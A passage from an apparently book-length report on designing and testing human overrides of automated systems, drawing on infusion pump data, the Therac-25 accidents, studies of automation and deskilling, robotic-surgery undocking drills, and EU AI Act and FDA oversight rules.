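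Between these extremes, designers often add a confirmation box or a field for entering a reason. A confirmation box makes the operator repeat a choice, usually with no new information. It can catch a slip of the finger, but an operator who is mistaken about the patient will probably confirm the mistake. If the same box appears all day, operators start to click through it automatically. A box is more likely to help if it shows a fact that might change the decision, such as "This is 10 times the current rate".

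Requiring operators to give a reason for an override has the same weakness. Hussain and colleagues' review found no clear gain from it, and a hurried clinician can get past it by typing a full stop or choosing the first item on the list. If the action is easy to reverse, an undo button lets operators correct slips without delaying those who meant to act.

### Limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps show how soft and hard stops work in nurses' everyday work. A "smart" pump compares the programmed dose with the hospital's limits for each drug. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020.

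| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change from the current rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |

Hard limits produced about 7% of the alerts but more than two thirds of the reprogramming. This comparison overstates their benefit, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a "good catch". At a hard limit, the pump forces a change whether the nurse has made a tenfold error or has a good reason for an unusual dose. The data do not show which of the original doses would have hurt a patient.

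*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) looked more closely at one newborn intensive care unit. Over three years, hard limits blocked 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by as much as 29 times. Nurses overrode 79% of alerts about the soft maximum, but they cancelled or reprogrammed the other 2,093 infusions. The share of infusions that triggered an alert was almost the same on day, evening and night shifts, so these data give no sign that nurses made more programming errors at night.

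Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of the hard stops by hand. Fifteen were true discrepancies, and five seemed to come from nurses who had set a high rate to fill the tubing quickly, because filling it at the normal rate takes an hour and their patients were urgent. The unit therefore needed a separate, safe way to fill the tubing. Raising the limit would have let through real overdoses, and without any change, nurses were learning that the alarm often meant nothing.

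A nurse can also get around a pump's hard stop by switching to a basic mode, which has no drug limits, and programming any rate. Nurses ran about 4% of infusions in basic mode in the Baxter data and 13% in the newborn unit, where the drug library lacked many of the fluids they used. A limit that blocks legitimate work could lead a hurried nurse to use the mode with the fewest checks. A hospital should find out how people will respond to a hard stop before adding it.

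Experimental evidence is more favourable to hard limits. AHRQ PSNet summarises a 2010 study in a simulated ward that compared traditional pumps, smart pumps, and smart pumps with bar-code scanning. Smart pumps seemed to reduce errors when nurses also scanned bar codes or when all limits were hard. But a simulation of set tasks may not reveal the workarounds that develop over months of real shifts.

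### The one-key restart on the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, made it very easy to override faults that should have stopped treatment. When the machine detected a fault it classed as minor, it paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". The operator could do this five times before the machine required a full reset. *The Operator Interface*, which describes the controls, adds that some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers.

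*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready". She started the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54".

The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed "P", as she normally did after a pause. But her fast editing had triggered a software fault, and the patient had received an overdose that later simulations put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, around 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180. He was getting up to look for help when the beam came on again, and he died five months later.

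The operator's response was reasonable given what she knew. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and at another clinic it reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator in Tyler also couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

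Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error with another patient. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise, saw "Malfunction 54" and rushed into the room instead of pressing "P". That patient received only one dose but also died. A better restart control could have prevented the second exposure in March but would not have made the machine safe. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but independent protective circuits kept its beam off, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

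Etherton warned at about the same time that workers may run a machine with no protection if they can easily restart it after a safety circuit fails. Therac-25 operators could continue by pressing one key, but to find out what was wrong they had to phone a physicist, who did not know either. Operators tend to make a habit of the easiest action, so that action should lead towards the safe state.

### Rules for an override control

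These cases suggest several rules, but few have been tested directly. In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared designs, "inferred" means the rule is based on accidents or related findings, and "convention" means standards require it.

| Rule | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One action puts the system into the safe state and keeps it there | Emergency-stop standards; the 737 MAX crews had to keep repeating their first override | Convention |
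| Nothing obstructs an urgent stop | The 1986 comparison of guarded and unguarded buttons | Tested |
| The control has the same place and effect in every mode | Enabling switches that work only in manual mode | Inferred |
| Restarting takes a separate, deliberate action | Emergency-stop standards; the "P" key | Convention |
| Nobody has to recall what a code means | "Malfunction 54" | Inferred |
| The display confirms that the override took effect | The false underdose on the Therac-25 | Inferred |
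| A block has an obvious, fast exit if anyone might need the order | The near-hard-stop trial | Delays observed in a trial; the remedy is inferred |
| The system asks for reasons afterwards | No clear gain from asking beforehand | Inferred |

The display should use a measurement to confirm that an override has worked, because a message that repeats the operator's command, such as "Stop selected", does not show that anything has stopped. It should also show when that measurement is unreliable. The sensors on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could not measure radiation beyond a certain level, and the software did not warn the operator when they had reached it, so an extreme overdose could look like an underdose.

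Sterz and colleagues suggest that asking for reasons afterwards can also discourage overrides, so the question should be short and optional. Someone should use the answers to fix the system. A hospital might ask only about recurring overrides, since these point to a wrong limit or a missing function.

Under these rules, an infusion pump could have a large stop key below the screen that works from every menu, including basic mode. One press would put the infusion into the safe state clinicians had chosen for that drug. The screen would then show "STOPPED 04:12, measured flow 0 ml/h", and the nurse would have to confirm the drug and rate to restart. If the sensor still detected flow, the screen would instead show "STILL FLOWING: close the clamp on the tube".

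## Planning what happens after the operator takes over

An operator who overrides a system takes over unfinished work, often at a bad moment. A nurse who stops a pump at 4 a.m. still has a patient who needs the drug, and may be tired, startled and out of practice at setting the dose by hand. The designer therefore has to plan what happens after the override as carefully as the control that triggers it.

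### Choosing the state that follows

| After the override | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A robot arm loses power next to a worker | Nothing at first, then a full restart |
| Stop in a controlled way | A motor brakes a heavy grinding wheel | Wait until it has stopped |
| Hold | A pump stays at its present rate and accepts no new commands from the software | Decide what to do before the hold becomes unsafe |
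| Fall back to a simpler automatic mode | An autopilot only keeps the aircraft level and on its heading | Make the decisions that the fuller mode used to make |
| Hand over to manual | A nurse squeezes a bag to breathe for a patient | The whole task, immediately |

The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's moving parts. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring those parts to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also uses the power to bring them to rest, but leaves it on afterward. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

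Some machines stop sooner if the power stays on to brake them. A heavy wheel may coast for a minute without power, while its motor could brake it in seconds. A category 1 stop suits such a machine better, as long as the fault hasn't disabled the brake.

Stopping is sometimes dangerous, as with a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. A patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes of a ventilator stopping, so an override that stops it has to lead straight to another way of breathing for the patient. In a reactor where chemicals give off heat as they combine, switching everything off also stops the stirrer and the cooling. Heat from the chemicals already inside can then build up until the vessel bursts. A safer override would stop the feed and leave the stirrer and the cooling running.

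A hold or a simpler mode gives a startled operator time to think, but it helps only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. It may also be safe only for a while:

time the state stays safe > time for a capable person to arrive + time to take over

Suppose a reactor has enough cooling water for 40 minutes after the feed stops. If the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to arrive and 15 to take over, the water runs out five minutes before the engineer has taken over. The plant needs a bigger tank or an engineer stationed closer to the site.

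### Returning to manual work

People who have been supervising a system often struggle when they have to do its work themselves, because they have lost track of the situation and their skills have faded. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. They took longer to make decisions after the failure, and this slowdown was associated with a poorer grasp of the situation. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the loss was greatest with a "consensual" system, which MITRE, a US research organisation, describes as one that decides and acts with the person's agreement. Apparently, clicking "agree" doesn't involve people enough to keep them ready.

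Manzey and colleagues ran two experiments on the simulated life-support plant that the Berlin group also used to study sleep loss. In the first, they randomly assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had an aid for the middle three of five 40-minute blocks and worked by hand in the first and last. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

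| What the aid did | Time to the correct repair order | Time oxygen was out of range, per block | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the actions needed | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault and carried out the actions once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

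The most automated aid gave the best results while it worked. When the students returned to manual work, those who had used either of the other aids controlled the oxygen better than in the first block, thanks to practice, but those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. They could still diagnose faults as well as the others, so they had fallen behind only in the work the aid had done for them.

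This is weak evidence for a general rule. The difference appeared when Manzey and colleagues combined the two less automated groups, and it was barely significant (p was about 0.04). But the students had used the aid for only two hours, and an operator who has relied on one for years may have lost much more.

An earlier experiment on nearly the same task suggests the opposite. Manzey and colleagues describe how Lorenz and colleagues (2002) tested an aid that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People did better when they returned to manual work after using it, apparently because they had spent the waiting time checking its diagnoses. A highly automated system may therefore do less damage if it leaves the operator time to follow what it is doing.

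Checking only helps if people take in what they see. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to catch it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace. An operator who has opened all the right screens may therefore still misunderstand the situation when taking over.

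In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid, and half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start. When the aid failed at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. After the early failure, trust in the aid gradually rose again over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but these students kept checking almost everything. Whether the aid had been right 5 times or 20 times before the final error made no detectable difference. Letting operators experience a failure during training therefore seems worthwhile, although this experiment ended before anyone had to return to manual work.

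### How much automation to give a tired operator

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more of the work at one of these stages or takes over later ones. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees. More automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance after people returned to manual work (−0.34) and a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29). It also went with a lower workload (−0.24), though this result was less certain.

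The loss seemed much worse when systems chose the action as well as analysing information. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after the return to manual work was −0.90, but that figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both on the Berlin life-support plant. The method also took into account only whether a difference was significant, not how large it was, so the weak result from the 56 students was counted as a correlation of −0.82.

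In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. More automation improved routine performance in one of these, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual work, and it found no effect.

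Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the trade-off on expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not properly test their claim. (They call the trade-off the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls further.) The dispute leaves the size of the loss among experienced operators uncertain. It seems unlikely to be zero, since people forget skills they don't use, but designers shouldn't rely on the laboratory results for a precise estimate.

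If the trade-off is real, more automation reduces total harm when:

share of events it handles × harm it avoids each time > share it fails on × extra harm when the operator takes over

Suppose a controller spares a patient one minute of low blood pressure each time it handles a drop, but adds 20 minutes each time it fails and an unpractised nurse has to take over. The controller reduces the total time the patient spends with low blood pressure if it fails on fewer than one drop in 21. But 20 continuous minutes could kill a patient who would survive 20 separate ones, so the hospital should insist on a far lower failure rate.

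A tired nurse probably gains more than a rested one from the controller while it works, but does worse when it fails. On the Berlin night shift, people whose aid had been doing the repairs did worse when it failed. One compromise is to let the system carry out routine actions at night but have it switch to a hold or a simpler mode when it fails, so that a tired operator never receives the whole task at once.

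### Getting a surgical robot out of the way

When a patient's heart stops during robotic surgery, the team has to undock the robot, which means taking out the instruments and detaching the robot's arms, before anyone can safely start chest compressions. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, note that no standard procedure for this is in wide use. The robot can also cause the emergency. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a survey at a Brazilian university hospital, 7 of 25 staff had encountered an emergency undocking, mostly because of power failures or an unstable system.

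Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, timed six teams responding to a simulated cardiac arrest in real operating theatres in Dresden. The teams learned of the exercise only as they entered the room, where a mannequin lay under surgical drapes on a steeply tilted table, with the robot attached and the lights off. After four or five minutes, the monitor showed a cardiac arrest. The teams then discussed the exercise, received a five-step flowchart and tried again the same day. Three to five months later, they faced a third, unannounced arrest.

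| Average | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until undocking began | 18.5 seconds | 12.8 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Duration of undocking | 29.7 seconds | 30.0 seconds | 33.0 seconds |
| Time until chest compressions began | 58.2 seconds | 46.8 seconds | 31.8 seconds |
| Time until the first electric shock | 102 seconds | 91 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Flowchart steps completed, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

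The teams saved time by starting sooner and, it seems, by wasting less time between steps. Undocking itself got no faster. From the first round to the third, the number of teams that switched on the lights rose from two of six to all six, and the number that communicated the emergency as the flowchart required rose from two to five.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so repetition and months of further experience may explain part of the gain. Team membership also changed before the third round. One slow run of 106 seconds raised the first average, though the median still fell from 51.5 to 34 seconds. Everyone took the hospital's yearly resuscitation training, so these teams probably started out more skilled than most.

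Teams took longer to undock the Hugo robot than the da Vinci (41 seconds versus 21), but they did not start chest compressions later (43 seconds versus 48, a difference that could be chance). In five of the nine Hugo runs, someone began compressions once the instruments were out, while up to two arms were still attached. This also explains why compressions in the third round began, on average, before undocking had finished. Hübler and colleagues advise against making this standard practice, because a team in a hurry might start with an instrument still inside the patient. A clear "all instruments out" display on the robot might make the earlier start safer.

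The Hugo also sounded warnings in six of its nine undockings, because people touched its contact strips while pulling it away. Hübler and colleagues saw no effect on the resuscitation, but the noise came just when team members needed to hear one another. After an override, a machine should silence alarms that only report the override's expected results.

Other work also points to coordination as the main problem. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) designed training that teaches each person's role as well as the undocking itself. The systematic review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulations by Zattoni and colleagues in which teams had to switch suddenly to open surgery. Teams cut the time they needed by 55%, and most of the errors came from the lack of a set order of tasks.

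### Skills that may fade over months

The Berlin experiments lasted hours, but a Polish study offers a first look at what may happen to experienced doctors over months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date.

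The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, some in the roughly three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Given the margin of error, the fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the result.

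Something other than lost skill might explain the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, partway through the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the new patients could have differed in other ways. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

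The results with the software switched on raise another doubt. In a randomised trial, the same product increased detection by about a fifth, which would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%. In the Polish centres, doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined more than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour an effect on the doctors, but in a later reply to critics they say their study generates hypotheses rather than definite conclusions.

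A larger Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
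|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks, a habit that could disappear once the software is permanently removed. The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks, because for the experienced doctors it is compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

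A doctor who relies on software most days and loses it during a fault is closer to the position of the Polish doctors. In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors can acceptably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided hospitals preserve the skills they need when the tool fails. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Such practice makes sense for any task that an override hands back to a person, and it should take place when staff are rested and the unit is quiet.

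### Deciding how an override ends

An override should normally last until someone deliberately ends it. On the 737 MAX, the software instead resumed five seconds after each correction. But people can forget a lasting override, for example if the next shift assumes that the automation is on. The screen should keep showing that the automation is off, who switched it off and when, and staff should mention the override at every handover.

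For some minor overrides, such as silencing an alarm, the greater danger is that the operator will forget to end them. These can expire after a set time, with a warning beforehand. An override should also cover no more than the operator intended, so rejecting one dose should not switch off dose checking for the whole ward.

Anyone present should be able to start an override, but ending one can require more checks. The person who ends it should be able to see what the system will do next, which usually rules out restarting a machine from another room while someone may be inside its fence. They should also know that the problem that prompted the override is gone. Lost sleep seems to make it harder to revise a plan, so it would be sensible for a rested colleague, if available, to confirm a risky restart.

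The display should first show the condition of the patient or the process, then how long that state will stay safe. It should next show the last settings and any action the system left unfinished, such as a partly delivered dose. An explanation of the fault can wait, unless the operator needs it to choose the next step.

Help should come without a separate request. The Dresden teams often forgot to switch on the lights or communicate the emergency, and a single control could do both. Even if the first helper isn't an expert, they can answer the phone and watch the other patients so that the operator is free to think.

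Suppose a controller adjusts a drug that raises blood pressure, and its sensor starts to read too low. The controller keeps increasing the dose until a nurse overrides it.

| Question | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| What state follows? | The pump returns to the last rate a clinician confirmed |
| What does the screen show first? | "Blood pressure 178/96, arm cuff, 04:13", then "Automatic control OFF. Rate 4 ml/h, confirmed 02:30" |
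| What help arrives? | The override calls a second nurse at once, and the doctor on call if nobody answers within two minutes |
| How long does it last? | Until someone ends it, with a reminder at the change of shift |
| Who may end it? | The nurse and a colleague together, after replacing the sensor and checking that it agrees with the cuff |

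## Testing the override with tired and busy operators, and monitoring it in use

Someone has to test the whole intervention with tired nurses, from noticing that a blood-pressure controller has gone wrong to stopping it and taking over, because a demonstration cannot show whether they will do this. The hospital also has to monitor how staff handle wrong advice once the system is in use, because any such test is short and uses few people.

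### Setting up a realistic test

Suppose the manufacturer of the blood-pressure controller wants to test the fault described earlier, in which the sensor reads too low and the dose keeps rising. The test might look like this:

| Element | In the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ward nurses, both new and experienced, who had no part in the design | Designers know where to look |
| State | Everyone comes at the end of a real night shift | The design has to work for tired people |
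| Other work | A second patient, charts to finish, and an actor who asks for the keys to the drug cupboard | A nurse with nothing else to do will probably watch the controller |
| Fault | Engineers corrupt the sensor signal itself | All the alarms that the real fault would cause then sound |
| Time | The simulated patient deteriorates as fast as a real one would | A slow nurse can then fail |
| Surprise | The controller works well for two hours and then fails once | Real faults usually follow a long run of good service |
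| End | The nurse controls the pressure by hand for 15 minutes | Stopping the controller does not by itself make the patient safe |

Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX left out the faulty sensor, and with it most of the alarms.

The manufacturer also needs comparison groups. It could randomly assign nurses to the old or the new interface, and have a third group work without a controller. The third group matters because people make some errors without automation, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did.

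A time limit can create time pressure, but it doesn't reproduce the effects of lost sleep, which seems to impair different steps. A simulation is also unlikely to frighten a nurse as much as a dying patient would. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the design works under severe stress, though bad results are still a strong reason to change it.

### The first unexpected error

The controller's first error is the most informative because the nurse has little reason to expect it. Afterwards, the nurse knows that the controller can fail and has probably guessed what the test is about, so a second error would mostly measure the behaviour of a nurse who is already alert to errors. In the life-support experiment with 88 students, those who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow its later wrong diagnosis.

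Each nurse therefore provides only one observation of the kind that matters most, so the test needs many nurses and is expensive. Suppose half of nurses follow the wrong advice with the old interface and a quarter do with the new one. The manufacturer needs about 58 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement.

Once the fault is no longer a surprise, the researchers can still repeat it to measure how quickly nurses find the stop key and how well they set the dose by hand. The researchers should report these results separately.

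Nurses on the same ward talk to one another, so to keep the error unexpected, the researchers should test them within a few days of each other, ask them not to discuss the session, and ask each one afterwards whether they expected a fault. Before the nurses agree to take part, the researchers can tell them that they will learn some details of the study only at the end.

Training can also reveal which error the test will contain. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) warns that if training dwells on one failure alert, crews may anticipate that failure in the test.

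### Choosing people who resemble the users

GAMA, the aircraft manufacturers' association, wrote this guide after reviewing the 737 MAX reports. It recommends airline pilots as the first choice for certification tests and the manufacturer's development test pilots as the last. The order is roughly reversed early in development, because people testing a half-finished design must be able to diagnose its problems. Pilots who helped develop the design or the test scenarios should not be participants.

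GAMA also recommends a mix of experience, from pilots with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft to those with more than 3,000. Tests of label wording should include pilots with different first languages, and tests of reach should include short and tall pilots. When the test focuses on one pilot, a "confederate" who knows the script can fly as the other and create the situation the researchers want to study, just as the actor does by asking the nurse for the keys.

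The guide has two gaps for anyone designing for tired operators. It mentions fatigue as a possible side effect of repeated tests, but does not recommend testing people who are already tired. It also calls for enough training beforehand to rule out lack of training as a cause of errors. This helps isolate design faults, but the results then apply to freshly trained crews, while a real fault may occur years after training. A hospital could leave several weeks between training and the test.

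### What to measure

Five measures cover most of the intervention:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations | Some people would have made the same error without advice |
| Right advice rejected | Right recommendations overridden / all right recommendations | A cautious rejection may do little harm |
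| Needed data checked | Deciding facts the operator looked at / all deciding facts | People can look at a number without taking it in |
| Time to a completed override | From the start of the fault until the system is in the safe state | The average leaves out people who never override |
| Success after takeover | Operators who keep the patient or process within limits / all who faced the fault | A mild case may stay within limits by itself |

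For numerical advice such as a dose, the weight of advice can show partial reliance that a simple count of acceptances would miss.

People who never complete the override need particular care in the analysis, because an average completion time leaves them out. Suppose 24 of 30 nurses stop the controller after an average of 50 seconds and the other six never do. The average makes the design look fast, although one nurse in five failed. A designer also can't plan for the 95th-percentile time, because only 80% of the nurses finished.

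The first two measures have to go together, because the overall override rate reveals almost nothing. Suppose three wards each receive 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and each ward overrides 10 of them, or 5%:

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 190 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 0% | 40% | 100% |
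| Share of right advice rejected | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 0 | 8 | 20 |

The last row assumes that overriding wrong advice leads to the right decision and that overriding right advice leads to a wrong one. An override log would show the same 5% rate for Wards A and C, even though Ward A made no wrong decisions and Ward C made more than the 10 it would have made by accepting all the advice.

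Overall accuracy is not much better as a measure. A ward that accepted everything without looking would be right 95% of the time.

Ten wrong recommendations are also too few to measure precisely how often a ward catches errors. Ward B caught six, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

### What a small test cannot prove

If no operator fails in a test, the true failure rate may still be substantial. When each operator has a probability p of failing, the probability that all n operators succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, one sets this to 5% and solves for p. The answer is close to a simple formula called the rule of three:

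highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of operators

With no failures among 30 operators, the true failure rate could therefore be about 10%. The approximation is poor for very small tests, so the first three rows of this table use the exact calculation:

| Operators or crews tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
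| 300 | 1% |

GAMA's guide, following European guidance, sets a target of three to five crews, with more than three for especially new or complex designs. Even if five crews perform flawlessly, almost half of all crews could still fail. The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble the real operators. If 300 rested nurses succeed, exhausted nurses could still fail at any rate.

Small tests are much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. If a quarter of operators misread a display, a test with 15 people has a 99% chance of including at least one who misreads it. If only one in 50 misreads it, the chance is 26%.

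Medical device manufacturers mostly use small tests to find out why each error happened. Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, they identify the situations in which a mistake could cause harm, test early versions to improve them, and then evaluate the finished interface. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, though 15 people are too few to establish an error rate. It also advises manufacturers to simulate dim lighting, multiple alarms, distractions and multitasking where these could affect use.

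Analysts can look for rare errors by working through the task on paper. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) notes that a test may miss such errors, and that trying to provoke one can require hints that distort the result. In its method, specialists in human factors, flying, system design and safety list the errors a crew could make. They judge how severe each would be, identify what would prevent or limit it, and then judge the severity again.

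For the blood-pressure controller, the team might consider a nurse who stops automatic control and later forgets that it is off. Without protection, the patient's pressure could fall unnoticed. A permanent "Automatic control OFF" message and an independent low-pressure alarm would make the error much less dangerous. A team using this method can only analyse errors it has thought of, so GAMA says that a simulator or flight test may still be necessary to confirm that the analysis has covered all the errors.

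### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it disregard, override or reverse its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (the official text with the amendments of July 2026). Providers must also enable these people to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state, and "to remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

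These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
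| AI in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and manufacturers can keep selling new units of the same model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage manufacturers from fixing a poor override, because a substantial redesign might bring an old product under the full requirements.

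Article 14 does not require providers to test the override with tired or busy people. The Act's risk management rules require providers to test their systems and consider the likely context of use, but they do not mention fatigue or workload.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as a duty to give notice, which a sentence in the manual might seem to satisfy. They argue for a stricter reading because the same article of the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and nobody can know whether a measure is effective without assessing it. The experiment with job applicants supports their concern, since a warning about errors made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices.

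They also point out that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, although the hospital or factory that uses the system controls the shifts and the workload. Another article requires the user organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. They think this requirement should include making staff aware of the bias, as far as the organisation can influence its causes.

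Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so expensive. A cheaper rule could require testing only where following wrong advice could kill or seriously injure someone within minutes.

### How the FDA treats urgent decisions

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device and so is not regulated as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that such software must meet. Under the fourth, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

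In FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the user does not have enough time to consider other information. The agency used to consider time-critical decisions under both the third and fourth criteria, but now considers them only under the fourth.

In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from routine data can avoid device requirements, but software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot. Similarly, software can avoid these requirements if it recommends care for chronic back pain, but not if it recommends care for acute pain after an injury.

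The experiments on time pressure described earlier gave more mixed results than the officials' statement suggests. But the FDA's conclusion does not depend on whether hurry makes doctors more trusting, because a doctor with ten seconds to act cannot review the basis for a recommendation that takes a minute to check.

The guidance is not binding and mainly sorts software into devices and non-devices, so it does not require testing under load either. But software for urgent decisions usually still counts as a device under it, so the agency's advice on simulating distractions and multiple alarms may apply.

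### Assumptions worth testing

Legal duties can be met on paper by an override that nobody is able to use. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, analyses the mistaken assumptions that lead to such arrangements. Several of them translate into tests:

| Assumption | A test of it |
|---|---|
| The system will hand over when it meets an unusual case | Give it a case outside its design and see whether it alerts anyone |
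| The operator has a working way to override it | Time the complete override with all the alarms sounding |
| The operator is in a fit state to take over | Run the test at night, with other work to do |
| The operator has the authority to decide | Have a senior colleague question the override, and see whether the operator persists |

A laboratory test would probably have missed the obstacles to overriding an algorithm used by Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

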